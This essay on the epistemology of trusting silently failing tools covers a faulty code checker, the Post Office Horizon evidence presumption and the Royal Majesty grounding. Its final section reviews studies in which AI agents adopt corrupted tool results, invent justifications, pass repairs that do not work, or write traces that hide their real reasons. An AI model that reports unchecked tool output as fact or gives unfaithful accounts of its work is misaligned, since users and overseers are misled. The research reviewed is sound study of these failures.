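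The last rule does better here. Goodman and Salow point out that what is typical affects how normal a situation is. If Anna typically goes to bed late, a situation where she does so again is more normal than one where she goes to bed early. Likewise, if a checker is often down, one more outage needs no special explanation.

The changed inputs raise a problem for the maker's rule. About 82% of the passed programs are now correct. If the manual covers the new programs, the checker is unreliable in some of its normal circumstances and the belief is unjustified. If the manual excludes them, the checker may be reliable in all of its normal circumstances, and then the belief is justified. So a warning not to use the checker on these programs would help justify beliefs about them. An agent that had read the warning would have a defeater, but one that hadn't would benefit from it. Reliability in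 normal circumstances therefore can't be enough to justify a belief based on a tool, and users also need some reason to think they are using the tool within its range.

If the checker has been broken from its first day, the result under the historical rule depends on whether earlier copies worked. A faulty copy of a proven checker is like a malformed heart, which keeps its function because earlier hearts worked. But a new kind of checker that has never worked has no normal circumstances under that rule. The maker's rule doesn't require a successful history, since Graham accepts that a failed invention can have a function it never fulfils. But if the design is bad, the checker would be unreliable even in the conditions its maker intended.

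All of these differences depend on letting a belief be justified in abnormal circumstances. In the 2023 chapter, Graham contrasts two theories of this. Alvin Plantinga, who modelled his theory on artifacts such as radios and airplanes, requires a faculty to be working properly in an environment suited to it. Bergmann drops the environmental requirement, so deceived people can still have justified beliefs. If we required the tool's present circumstances to be normal, every cell in the table would be "no". An engineer deciding whether to release a program needs this stricter standard, because working well in other circumstances won't make the program any safer.

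### An evaluator that was faulty during training

Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and rewards it whenever an evaluator passes one. The model learns to treat a pass as showing that a program is correct. But the evaluator passed every program throughout training, so the model never encountered it in working order.

Training a model resembles the trial-and-error learning that, according to Graham, can give a habit a function. But this model's habit of trusting passes persisted because it brought rewards, and a faulty evaluator gives rewards whether or not the programs are correct. The habit therefore doesn't have the function of reliably producing true beliefs. On Graham's account, the model's beliefs would lack even the lowest grade of warrant. The agent in the original example may keep that warrant, even if the passes it relies on today are equally worthless, because its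 reliance developed while passes were good evidence.

*Dois exorcismos para afastar o novo génio maligno* (Faria, 2017) discusses the closest philosophical parallel, an objection by Richard Fumerton. Fumerton imagines someone whom a demon has designed to be deceived. This person's ways of forming beliefs are unreliable in the conditions they were made for, so a theory of justification based on normal conditions implies that the beliefs are never justified. But the person's experiences are just like ours, and Fumerton finds it intuitive that the beliefs are justified.

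Faria replies by separating subjective from objective justification. Subjective justification requires a belief to fit the evidence and have no undefeated defeaters. Objective justification requires a process that is reliable in normal conditions. The person the demon designed has only subjective justification. An ordinary person deceived by a demon has both kinds, but is in a bad environment. Knowledge requires both kinds and a good environment. By analogy, the model has at most subjective justification, the agent with the newly broken checker has both kinds, and an agent with a working checker has all three.

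This ranking is plausible while the evaluator is broken but has a strange result once someone repairs it. After the repair, 97.9% of the programs that pass are correct. Yet under the historical rule, the repaired evaluator is in *abnormal* circumstances, because the faulty ones were formative, and the model's beliefs still lack objective justification. Graham could say that the habit will acquire a new function if it now persists because it leads to true beliefs, but the first beliefs after the repair would still be unwarranted, like Swampman's. The repair matters more than the history for deciding whether to rely on the model's conclusions.

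The maker's rule gives the opposite verdict because the evaluator's designers intended it to reject faulty programs. The users' rule depends on whose expectations count. The trainers may have had good evidence that the evaluator worked, while the model may have had none apart from its rewards. These two rules can therefore excuse the people best placed to discover the fault before training.

### The presumption that a computer was working

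Courts face a practical version of the question whenever a prosecution relies on a computer's output. In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the accuracy of its output. It also required proof that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the output inaccurate. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), Parliament repealed the section in 1999, following a 1997 recommendation by the Law Commission. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. If a party shows that it may not have been, whoever relies on the evidence has to prove that it was.

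This presumption relies on a view about how computers normally fail. The Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports Paul Marshall's argument that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are visible to the operator and that most result from what the operator enters. If both assumptions were true, silent failures would be rare, and the fact that an operator had noticed nothing wrong would be good evidence that the computer had worked.

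Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had bugs that subpostmasters, who ran the branches, couldn't see. It showed shortfalls in their accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted them for the missing money. The Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had supported the change in the law, and knew about bugs in Horizon but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. According to Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. Litigation established in 2019 that the software was unreliable, courts began overturning convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed the rest in 2024.

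The presumption applied a general claim about computers to one system with a much worse record. It also made the defendants responsible for finding evidence held by the Post Office. The lack of reports was poor evidence that Horizon worked, because the Post Office kept quiet about the faults it knew about.

Smith's standard would have directed attention to the rise in convictions instead. Mayer Brown's figures imply that convictions went from about 8 a year in the preceding 11 years to more than 50 a year. Such a rise needs an explanation, and faulty software was at least as plausible as a sudden wave of theft by subpostmasters.

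Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022) records a minister saying in May 2022 that the government had no plans to review the presumption, because it applied widely and was rebuttable. By January 2025, however, the government had asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable. The Ministry of Justice suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts from Horizon or the results of automated fraud detection. The reform would exclude evidence that a device merely records, which the ministry took to include text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. But a breathalyser doesn't merely record, because it calculates a result from a breath sample and could get it wrong without any sign.

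The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and notes that changing the presumption wouldn't stop people from misleading a court. This is true, but the Post Office would have found it harder to keep quiet if it had needed to show that Horizon worked. The ministry accepts that a change could help defendants and put more responsibility on whoever supplies the evidence. It worries mainly that requiring proof for every device could make cases take longer.

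The ministry stopped taking responses in April 2025. In September 2026 its website still said a summary of them would follow "in due course", and the presumption apparently still applies. Other work on the scandal has continued. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reported in October 2026 that more than 14,000 postmasters had received over £1.7 billion. It also announced an independent investigation of the software used before Horizon, but no change to the presumption.

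### What a specification should contain

Because each rule has gaps, it is safer to write down a tool's normal circumstances than to leave people to infer them. A specification for the checker might say:

> Version 4.2 is for Python programs of up to 500 lines, from a supply in which about 70% are correct. In its last test, on 1 March, it passed 10 of 200 faulty programs. An automatic test submits two faulty programs every night. The infrastructure team approves all changes and reports all faults to users.

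The version matters because an old version's track record applies to a new one only if the changes preserve whatever made the old one accurate. This is a reason to identify the tool precisely enough to know which record applies. Version numbers are only a convenient way to do this, and they fail if a supplier updates a language model without changing its name.

The strongest case is for specifying the range of inputs, because a tool can only be reliable over some range. The specification should also describe the mix of inputs. If only 30% of the submitted programs were correct, a checker in perfect working order would be right about 89% of the programs it passed, compared with 97.9% when 70% are correct. The 500-line limit is a practical choice, since the maker could have tested longer programs.

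The date of the last check matters because evidence that a tool works weakens over time. Goodman and Salow recognize that large errors are less abnormal on an unreliable scale, so Bjorn's knowledge of his weight depends on what he knows about his scale. They say he could learn how reliable it is from other people or by repeatedly weighing standard weights. Either would support trusting the scale now only if it has probably not changed since. If the checker had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing silently each night and nobody tested it, the expected share of correct programs among those it passed would fall below 95% after about 77 nights. These are reasons to record the date, but the right interval between checks depends on failure rates and how much effort checking takes.

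When a tool is monitored, the absence of a warning is evidence only against failures the monitoring would detect. Testing a checker on two faulty programs a night will expose it if it passes everything, but may not if it has stopped detecting a single type of fault. The arguments therefore support stating which failures the monitoring can detect, while the choice of method is a practical matter. Reformers want similar safeguards in the courts. One person quoted by Computer Weekly calls for regular review of computer systems and disclosure of their technical standards and performance. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice that responded to the ministry's call for evidence, wants continuous monitoring of the reforms themselves and funding for judicial training.

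The requirement to name who is responsible for changes is mainly practical, unless Goldberg's later view of instruments is right. But if a named team has to report faults and usually does, the absence of a report is evidence that the checker works. Naming the team is not enough to provide that evidence, since everyone knew who was responsible for Horizon.

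## When the reasoner should have noticed the failure

By Engel's definition, the agent with the broken checker is personally justified only while it has no undefeated reason to doubt that the checker works. A perfectly silent failure would never give the agent such a reason, but few failures are perfectly silent. For example, a checker that passes everything produces long runs of passes, and an agent that keeps a log has a record of them even if it never reads the log. How long the agent stays justified therefore depends on how silent the failure was, and on whether a reason for doubt counts when the agent overlooks it or has never looked for it.

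### Doubts a reasoner has, overlooks or never finds

In *The No Defeater Clause*, Graf (2025) classifies defeaters by whether the believer has the evidence, could get it, or should have got it. Suppose an engineer writes a message warning that the checker now passes everything. If the agent has read the message and remembers it, it has a defeater and should stop accepting programs. If it read the message yesterday but doesn't think of it today, it has the defeater but overlooks it. If it hasn't read the message, it doesn't have the defeater, though perhaps it should.

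Graf's example is an unopened letter with news of a friend's whereabouts. If the letter is on your desk, you should have read it. If it is on a colleague's desk, you could have read it but had no duty to. If it is still at the post office, you couldn't have read it.

In a case that Graf adapts from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, an optometrist tells Alice that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. Alice rejects this for no good reason, and on her way out she sees a car accident. Her belief that there was an accident is true but seems unjustified. Lackey thinks that Alice ought to doubt her eyesight, and that this missing doubt defeats her belief. Graf thinks the optometrist's evidence defeats it directly. On either explanation, an agent that reads the engineer's warning and dismisses it is no longer justified.

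Lackey also holds that a groundless doubt can defeat a justified belief, because the doubt conflicts with the belief. Graf replies that a reasoner should drop a groundless doubt. If such doubts could defeat justified beliefs, an agent that began to suspect a working checker for no reason would lose its justification for accepting anything the checker passed.

It is harder to say whether overlooked evidence makes a belief unjustified when that evidence is also hard to recall. Caroline, another of Graf's characters, believes that the tip of the tongue is mainly responsible for tasting sweetness. She learned this at school and double-checked it in her old biology book, but she has forgotten that a professor once told her it was a misconception. Graf thinks her belief is still justified, because she has been careful. A theory that counts everything stored in her memory as evidence implies that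 it is unjustified. Similarly, a software agent could have a warning stored among millions of log entries, with nothing to prompt a search for it. It seems harsh to say that this agent is as unjustified as one that ignores the last message it read.

### The dispute over evidence the reasoner should have gathered

Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, argues that someone can be at fault for not knowing something that others legitimately expect them to know, even if their evidence put them in no position to know it. Simion's *Defeat* gives a typical case. Dr Jones is close to retirement and has stopped reading medical research. He still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers, although it is common knowledge that bacteria do. Nothing he has read or heard counts against his belief, yet it seems unjustified. Goldberg can attribute this to people's expectation that doctors keep up with research.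 An agent that has never tested its checker is in a similar position if its users may reasonably expect it to.

According to Simion's *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, Goldberg bases these expectations on people's need to cooperate. Two people can't sensibly move a sofa together unless each can expect the other to form reliable beliefs about where it is. Simion objects that a community may have bad expectations, or none. On Goldberg's view, if people in a society never shared information about sexual assault, nobody could expect others to believe victims, so a victim's word would not count against anyone's belief that the attacker was innocent. Likewise, if a team of engineers never expected anyone to test a checker, their carelessness would make the agent's beliefs easier to justify.

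Simion agrees with Goldberg that Dr Jones's belief is unjustified but explains it differently. On her account, a defeater is a fact that someone is in a position to know and that makes their belief less probable on their evidence. The agent could discover its checker's fault by submitting two programs it knows to be faulty. If being able to run this test puts the agent in a position to know about the fault, its beliefs become unjustified the moment the checker breaks, even if it tested the checker an hour earlier. That seems too strict, so Simion's account needs to limit how much work it can take to discover a fact that someone counts as being in a position to know.

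Graham and Jack Lyons set a limit by counting only what a good way of forming beliefs could work out from states the believer is already in, because they don't want an unopened encyclopedia to give its owner warrant for everything in it. On their account, an untested checker gives the agent no defeater, but neither does a warning the agent refuses to open. Simion thinks this is too lenient. She describes a scientist, Bill, who is so biased that he stops listening whenever a woman talks about science. When a female colleague explains why his experiment was seriously flawed, he takes in none of it, and Graham and Lyons have to say that his belief in the result is as justified as before.

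Nottelmann, the main critic of this kind of defeat, argues in *Against normative defeat* (2021) that it would be more bizarre than its defenders recognize. He thinks people like Dr Jones can have justification, though it is lucky or undeserved. One strange result of such defeat is that if the engineer deleted the warning before the agent opened it, the agent's belief might change from unjustified to justified, although nothing about the agent or the checker had changed. Feldman and Conee also accept undeserved justification. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes them as saying that "Justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions."

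Much of this dispute disappears once we count the agent's knowledge of its own checking as evidence. If the agent knows that nobody has tested the checker for 77 nights, it already has evidence for being less confident, because on the earlier figures the expected share of correct programs has fallen to about 95%. Evidentialists can criticize the agent for ignoring that evidence without appealing to evidence it lacks.

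The two sides still disagree about an agent that has good but misleading evidence that someone tests its checker every night. Goldberg's *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016) discusses cases like this, in which someone has misleading evidence about whether there is more evidence to find. According to Graf, Goldberg holds people strictly liable for evidence they should have had. On that view, if the agent should have had the test results, its belief is unjustified.

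Graf instead proposes that a belief is undefeated if the believer has, and relies on, evidence that all the relevant evidence, including any they haven't seen, supports it on balance. A doctor who makes a diagnosis from a blood test, for instance, should have evidence that such tests are reliable and that she reads them well, but she can still be justified when she misses something. The agent with false evidence of nightly tests meets this condition, while an agent with no idea whether its checker was reliable would not, even if the checker happened to work. Graf's verdict is the better one for personal justification, because the false reports come from another trusted source that has failed silently, and the agent has treated them as responsibly as it treated the checker.

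### What a run of passes reveals

No one disputes that the agent has the evidence in its own log. Suppose the earlier 1% chance of an overnight fault also applies to a checker that never gives error messages, and that the fault makes it pass every program. Of 10,000 agents in this position, 100 will have broken checkers, and all 100 will see ten passes in a row. A working checker passes 70.1% of programs, so its chance of passing ten in a row is 0.701¹⁰, or about 2.9%. About 284 of the other 9,900 agents will therefore see ten passes too. Of the 384 agents that see ten passes, 100 have a broken checker, which is 26%.

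| Passes in a row since last night | Chance that the checker passes everything | Chance that the latest program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 97.5% |
| 7 | 11% | 94.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 90.6% |
| 13 | 51% | 83.8% |
| 20 | 92% | 72.1% |

If outright belief requires 95% confidence, then after about seven passes in a row the agent should stop believing that the programs that passed are correct. If it carries on as before, it is overlooking a defeater it has. If the chance of a silent fault were 1 in 1,000 instead, it would take 20 passes for the fault to become more likely than not.

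These figures assume that the programs are independent, that 70% of them are still correct, that any fault began before the run did, and that the agent counts from a point it chose in advance. A working checker passes ten programs in a row about once every 113 programs on average, so finding such a run somewhere in a long log is weak evidence of a fault. The programmers might also have improved. If every program were now correct, a working checker would pass ten in a row 82% of the time, and the agent couldn't tell improvement from a fault by the run alone.

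Submitting programs known to be faulty is quicker and avoids this last problem. A working checker passes only 5% of faulty programs, so one pass raises the chance that the checker is broken from 1% to 17%, two raise it to 80%, and three to 99%. A single rejection shows that the checker doesn't pass everything. The figures for two and three passes assume that a working checker's errors are independent. If two programs contain the same mistake and the checker always gives them the same result, the second pass adds no evidence and the chance stays at 17%.

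A fault that affects only rare inputs is very hard to notice. Suppose the checker now wrongly passes every program that uses a certain library, and 1 program in 1,000 does. Its overall pass rate rises only from 70.1% to 70.13%. If the agent started with a 1% suspicion of this particular fault, ten passes in a row would raise it to about 1.004%. Testing the checker on randomly chosen faulty programs wouldn't help much either, since the agent would need about 700 of them for an even chance of including one that uses the library. Someone who already suspected the library could find the fault with two or three well-chosen tests. Until someone finds it, the agent has no reason for doubt and remains personally justified, even though about 30% of the library-using programs it accepts are faulty.

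### How much checking is owed

More checking always reduces the risk of missing a fault, but it also costs something. Suppose the agent handles ten programs a day and doesn't watch its pass rate. A broken checker lets through 2.85 more faulty programs a day than a working one, and each costs $1,000 to put right. If the chance of a silent failure is 1 in 1,000 each night, and a test reliably detects it, the interval between tests that keeps the total cost lowest is roughly

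> T = √(2C / pD)

where C is the cost of a test, p is the nightly chance of failure and D is the daily damage from a broken checker, here $2,850. A $10 test is worth running about every three days, and a $1,000 test about every 26 days. Because of the square root, making tests a hundred times more expensive lengthens the best interval only tenfold. If each faulty program did a hundred times more damage, the agent should test ten times as often.

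This calculation determines when the agent should test, not when its beliefs are justified. After 26 nights without a test, the agent should still be about 97% confident in a program that passes. Conversely, an agent that is 98% confident may still have a duty to test again if the program will control hospital equipment. The duty to check depends on the stakes, while the strength of the evidence doesn't, which is a good reason to treat them separately.

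Each test also relies on another source. The agent knows that its test programs are faulty because someone ran them or another tool rejected them, and that source could have failed too. If the agent had to check every source before relying on it, it could never rely on any. One way to stop this regress is to allow some trust without a prior check. Pollock and Cruz, in a passage that Graf quotes, say that you may believe something is red if it looks red and you have no reason to think otherwise. This rule is plausible for eyesight but too generous for a newly installed checker with no track record.

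In practice, the regress matters less at each step if the sources fail independently. Suppose a test program submits two faulty programs every night and reports whether the checker rejected both. The test program has a 1% chance of being broken, in which case it always reports that the checker rejected both. If the test program and the checker fail independently, a good report lowers the chance that the checker passes everything from 1% to about 1 in 9,000. An equally good check on the test program would lower that chance to about 1 in 900,000, but the second check will rarely be worth the effort. This explains why a careful agent can stop after one or two checks, though it doesn't answer a sceptic who asks what justifies trusting any source at all.

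If a single fault would break both the checker and the test program, a good report doesn't lower the chance that the checker is broken, which stays at about 1%. Ten more checks that the same fault would disable wouldn't lower it either.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how each officer missed the error, which it traces to a loose cable.

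The ship's GPS receiver calculated its position from satellite signals. About an hour after the ship left on 9 June, the antenna cable came apart, and by 1:12 p.m. the receiver had lost the satellites for good. It fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading and here did not correct for drift. The receiver chirped for one second and showed "DR" in small letters, but the receiver was in the chart room behind the officers' usual position, and the installer hadn't connected its external alarm. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker hadn't programmed the autopilot to read that mark. For the next 33 hours the map on the officers' radar screen showed the ship on course and gave no sign of the failure.

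The ship had several ways to detect the error:

| Check | What it relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm comparing the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate | The same compass and speed readings as the receiver's estimate | It never sounded |
| Hourly positions on a paper chart | The GPS receiver | They agreed with the map |
| Loran-C, a separate positioning system | Radio stations on land | It was right, but officers didn't compare it carefully |
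| Depth alarm | An echo sounder | It was set to 0 metres, not the usual 3, so it couldn't warn anyone |
| Lookouts | Eyesight | They reported unexpected lights and discoloured water |

The first two checks could not reveal the error, because they would be wrong whenever the receiver's estimates were. The depth alarm might have given 40 minutes' warning.

The officers did have reason to trust the GPS. It had worked well for three and a half years, and when it had briefly lost its signal before, the position alarm had usually sounded. So the alarm's silence was some evidence that nothing was wrong, and they probably didn't know that the alarm couldn't detect this kind of failure.

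The navigator tested the equipment before departure, and at about 12:30 p.m. he found that GPS and Loran-C agreed to within about a mile. He was justified in relying on the GPS then, and for a while after the cable failed. His justification became doubtful the first time he read a position from the receiver after 1:12 p.m., because "DR" was on the same small screen. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant, but they testified that they hadn't seen them. The other two had taken their own readings by about 9 p.m., so by then all three had missed the letters. The NTSB suggests that the officers may have learned to ignore the letters because they had often appeared during brief signal problems, which is closer to an excuse than a justification.

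Loran-C would not have exposed the error immediately. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, the GPS was only about a mile off after two hours, which was within the usual difference between the two systems near Bermuda. By 8 p.m. it would have been 3 or 4 miles off, and a careful comparison would have given anyone a reason for doubt.

The chief officer, on duty from 4 to 8 p.m. on the day of the accident, testified that he compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. The GPS was probably about 14 miles out by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. At 6:45 p.m. he saw an object on the radar where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Radar didn't depend on the GPS, so the match was evidence that the ship was on course,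 but glare kept him from identifying the buoy by sight. He should have told the master and the next officer that he hadn't confirmed it. His reliance on the GPS was already doubtful because he had missed the letters.

The second officer took over at 8 p.m. At about 8:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, but he did nothing. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the traffic lanes. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He was using the GPS to dismiss the evidence against it. Even if we overlook the missed letters, his reliance on the GPS was justified only until the red lights appeared. By 9:45 p.m., when the master asked about the buoy, the second officer clearly had a defeater.

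He also ignored a later report of blue and white water ahead, shortly before the ship ran aground at 10:25 p.m. But the NTSB did not blame him for failing to answer fishermen who radioed a cruise ship at 8:42, because the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he thought he was. The call would have seemed relevant only to someone who already doubted the GPS.

The master asked about both buoys and received false or incomplete answers. On his last visit to the bridge before the grounding, he looked at the chart and the map but checked neither the GPS receiver nor Loran-C. By Engel's definition, he was arguably justified until the ship suddenly veered at about 10:20 p.m., because nothing he had seen or heard gave him reason to doubt.

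On Goldberg's view, the master may have lost his justification much earlier, because good seamanship requires at least two independent sources of position. However, the cruise line instructed officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes without specifying how. He may therefore have met the standard if the company's expectations set it, but he did not meet the wider profession's standard.

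## What AI agents do when a tool fails silently

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* kept trusting their GPS receiver after it lost its signal, and overlooked signs that something was wrong. To test whether AI agents do the same, researchers have secretly corrupted a tool's results and watched what the agents did next. These agents are language models that can call tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

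In an early experiment reported in *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with answers from a broken calculator. The researchers had corrupted each answer by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or reversing the sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it, and their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. But warnings were less helpful in another task, where the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answers, half of which were correct. There, they made the smaller models reject many correct answers. All five models are now old, but later experiments have found similar problems in much newer ones.

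### How often agents adopt wrong results

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three tools. The models answered 418 factual questions using web search, summarized documents using reports from a second language model, and solved 300 arithmetic problems using a code executor. The researchers corrupted only the part of each result that mattered for the answer. For example, search results for a question about who the chancellor of Germany is might name a former chancellor.

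| Tool | Model adopted the wrong result | Model adopted it on items it could get right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after receiving corrupted search results. In a smaller search test, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted about half of the wrong results. Across search and code execution, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong result included a warning to the user about a conflict, and most of those came from one model, Muse Glimmer.

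These figures alone don't establish overreliance, which means accepting a source's results more often than its reliability and the available signs of trouble support. On average, the models answered about 55% of the search questions correctly from memory. Six of them also took the test with sound search results and got about 94% right. If errors of memory and search are independent, then out of 1,000 questions, search would be right and memory wrong on about 423, and the reverse would be true on about 33. A model that knows only that its memory and its search results disagree should therefore usually believe the search results.

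Absurd results are better evidence of overreliance. When the corrupted search results gave "11" as the chancellor of Germany, or a similarly unrelated answer to another question, the models still adopted the answer 12.6% of the time. Six models also adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers that came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to the tool, but the models could reject these numbers in some settings.

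### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

An agent may notice a fault but fail to work around it, or reach its goal without noticing the fault. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents noticed faults and whether they reached their goals. The study ran 1,920 trials, using six models and 24 multi-step tasks such as booking travel and trading shares. In most trials, one tool call either produced an error message or silently returned a wrong value in the usual format, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item.

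Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with a silently wrong value, and 26.8% of trials with a sound result. This reaction is weak evidence of a silent fault because it is only about 2.2 times as likely after a wrong value as after a sound one. If one result in 100 were silently wrong and the rest sound, only about 2.2% of the results that agents treated as a problem would be wrong.

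Kraishan also compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds recovered about equally often. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, so these results may not hold for reasoning models in general.

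Silent faults had little effect on the final state the agents reached. Runs with a silent fault reached the same final state as a separate fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. Kraishan points out that a wrong value may change what an agent tells the user without changing what it does.

Silent failures do much more damage when the agent can't finish the task without dealing with the wrong value. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a test in which the agent usually has to retry the faulty tool or find a way around it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when all the tools worked, but about 6% when one silently returned wrong values.

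In programming, the closest real counterpart to the broken checker may be the tests that agents write for themselves. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to software in stages, and hidden tests showed whether each stage was correct. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% were correct, compared with 50.4% of all stages. This implies that correct work was only about 1.1 times as likely as incorrect work to pass the agent's own tests. The ratio for the working checker in the running example was 19.6.

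A test that is sound in general can also give a pass that is no evidence of a working repair. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a model that had to repair a "flush" command, which makes a program send its waiting output immediately. The model instead made the program flush its output whenever it wrote anything. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and then checked only whether a flush had happened at any point. The repair passed, although the command still didn't work.

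### Misleading tools and ignored tools

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent does better with no information from a tool than with misleading information. They kept the instructions and available actions the same and varied only what the tool returned. The table shows scores out of 100 on questions that require combining several facts. The scores measure how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

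| Model | Sound search results | No search results | Misleading search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

Both models did far worse when every search returned misleading results than when they had no results at all. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 when only the first search returned misleading results and later ones were sound.

These scores don't imply that agents should avoid search, because search engines rarely mislead so persistently. If the scores carried over to a mixture of good and misleading search engines, Qwen2.5-7B would do better without search only when more than about 56% of its questions went to a misleading one. For GPT-4o, the figure would be about 21%, because it answers more questions correctly without search. So a tool has to be more reliable to help a model that is more capable without it.

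The opposite fault is to ignore a tool that works. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a tool, in fields such as finance and medicine. Soni chose tool answers that contradicted what a model would probably remember, and counted a task as a success if the model used the tool's answer. The best model, Grok-4.3, did so 86.3% of the time. Most models failed mainly by not calling the tool at all. Seventeen models called the tool but ignored its result in less than 6% of tasks, while the smallest Llama model did so in 30%.

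ToolFailBench therefore rewards agents for letting a tool overrule memory, which Yang and colleagues count as a failure. An agent can't do well on both tests if nothing in the task indicates which one it is taking. An agent that always believes its tools would do very well on ToolFailBench but seem too trusting on Yang and colleagues' test, even though it behaved the same way on both.

A better test includes a sign of trouble and checks whether the agent responds to it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one way, such as a failed tool or conflicting evidence. The agent should act in one version and hold back in the other, and it gets credit only if it does both, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

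### Which agents had a reason for doubt

Suppose an agent looks up an obscure statistic, gets a plausible but wrong one and reports it. If the agent had no reason to distrust the search engine, it is in the same position as the agent with the newly broken checker. On Engel's account, the agent is personally justified, although its belief isn't. This assumes that such agents have beliefs, or something close enough to beliefs to assess in the same way.

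Other agents did have a reason for doubt. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning, or traces, of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in cases where it had adopted the code executor's wrong number. The model mentioned a conflict in 88% of these traces and stated the correct number in 73%. These agents had a defeater, so they fail Engel's personal test too, unless they had other grounds that outweighed the doubt.

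Without the tool, this model solved about 88% of the problems, whereas a working code executor almost never gets arithmetic wrong. If one executor in 100 were faulty, then out of 1,000 problems, only the model would be right on about 9 and only the executor on about 123. A model that noticed a conflict between its own answer and the executor's could therefore reasonably suspect its own working first. But the conflict would also raise the chance that the executor was faulty from 1% to about 7.5%, and the model could easily check. The researchers had altered every number the executor printed, so running 2 + 2 would have exposed the fault.

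When a tool returns an impossible result, no reason to trust the tool outweighs the doubt. If an agent uses the executor to add two positive numbers and reports the negative total it gets back, it has no excuse for trusting the tool.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues labelled corrupted search results with a reliability score of 0.10 and told six models to take the labels into account. The models still adopted the wrong result 71.5% of the time, compared with 73.7% when the score was 0.95. Some models may not have known the right answer, but this doesn't excuse confidently repeating something from a source labelled as unreliable. We can say this without reading any traces, because the warning was in the agents' input.

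It is harder to judge the agents in Kraishan's trials that didn't react to a silently wrong value. Some of the wrong values contradicted information the agent already had, such as a fuel reading larger than the tank. Others were plausible, so there may have been nothing to notice. The rate of 58.8% covers both kinds of value, so we can't tell from it how many agents overlooked a defeater.

Researchers could separate these cases by giving agents the same wrong value with and without evidence that it is wrong. For example, a tool could report 60 litres of fuel to two groups of agents, only one of which already knows that the tank holds 50 litres. If both groups accept the report equally often, the informed group is ignoring a defeater. The researchers would also need to record everything each agent received, including earlier messages, and should test what it can work out without the tool.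 A third group should get a correct reading, because an agent that distrusts every reading isn't responding to the evidence either.

### Whether a written trace shows the agent's reasons

A trace that states the correct answer shows that the agent produced that answer, but not what led it to choose another. Kraishan cites Turpin and colleagues, who showed that a model's written reasoning can rationalize an answer that came from a cue it never mentions. He also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that reasoning models only sometimes mention the hints that influenced them.

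The absence of doubt in a trace is even weaker evidence. Kraishan measured noticing by having another model judge what the agent wrote, so an agent that detected a fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. Yang and colleagues had full traces for the Qwen models but only summaries for the GPT and Gemini models. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in only 4.1% of the cases where it adopted a wrong number from the code executor. The model may have rarely noticed a conflict, or the summaries may have left it out.

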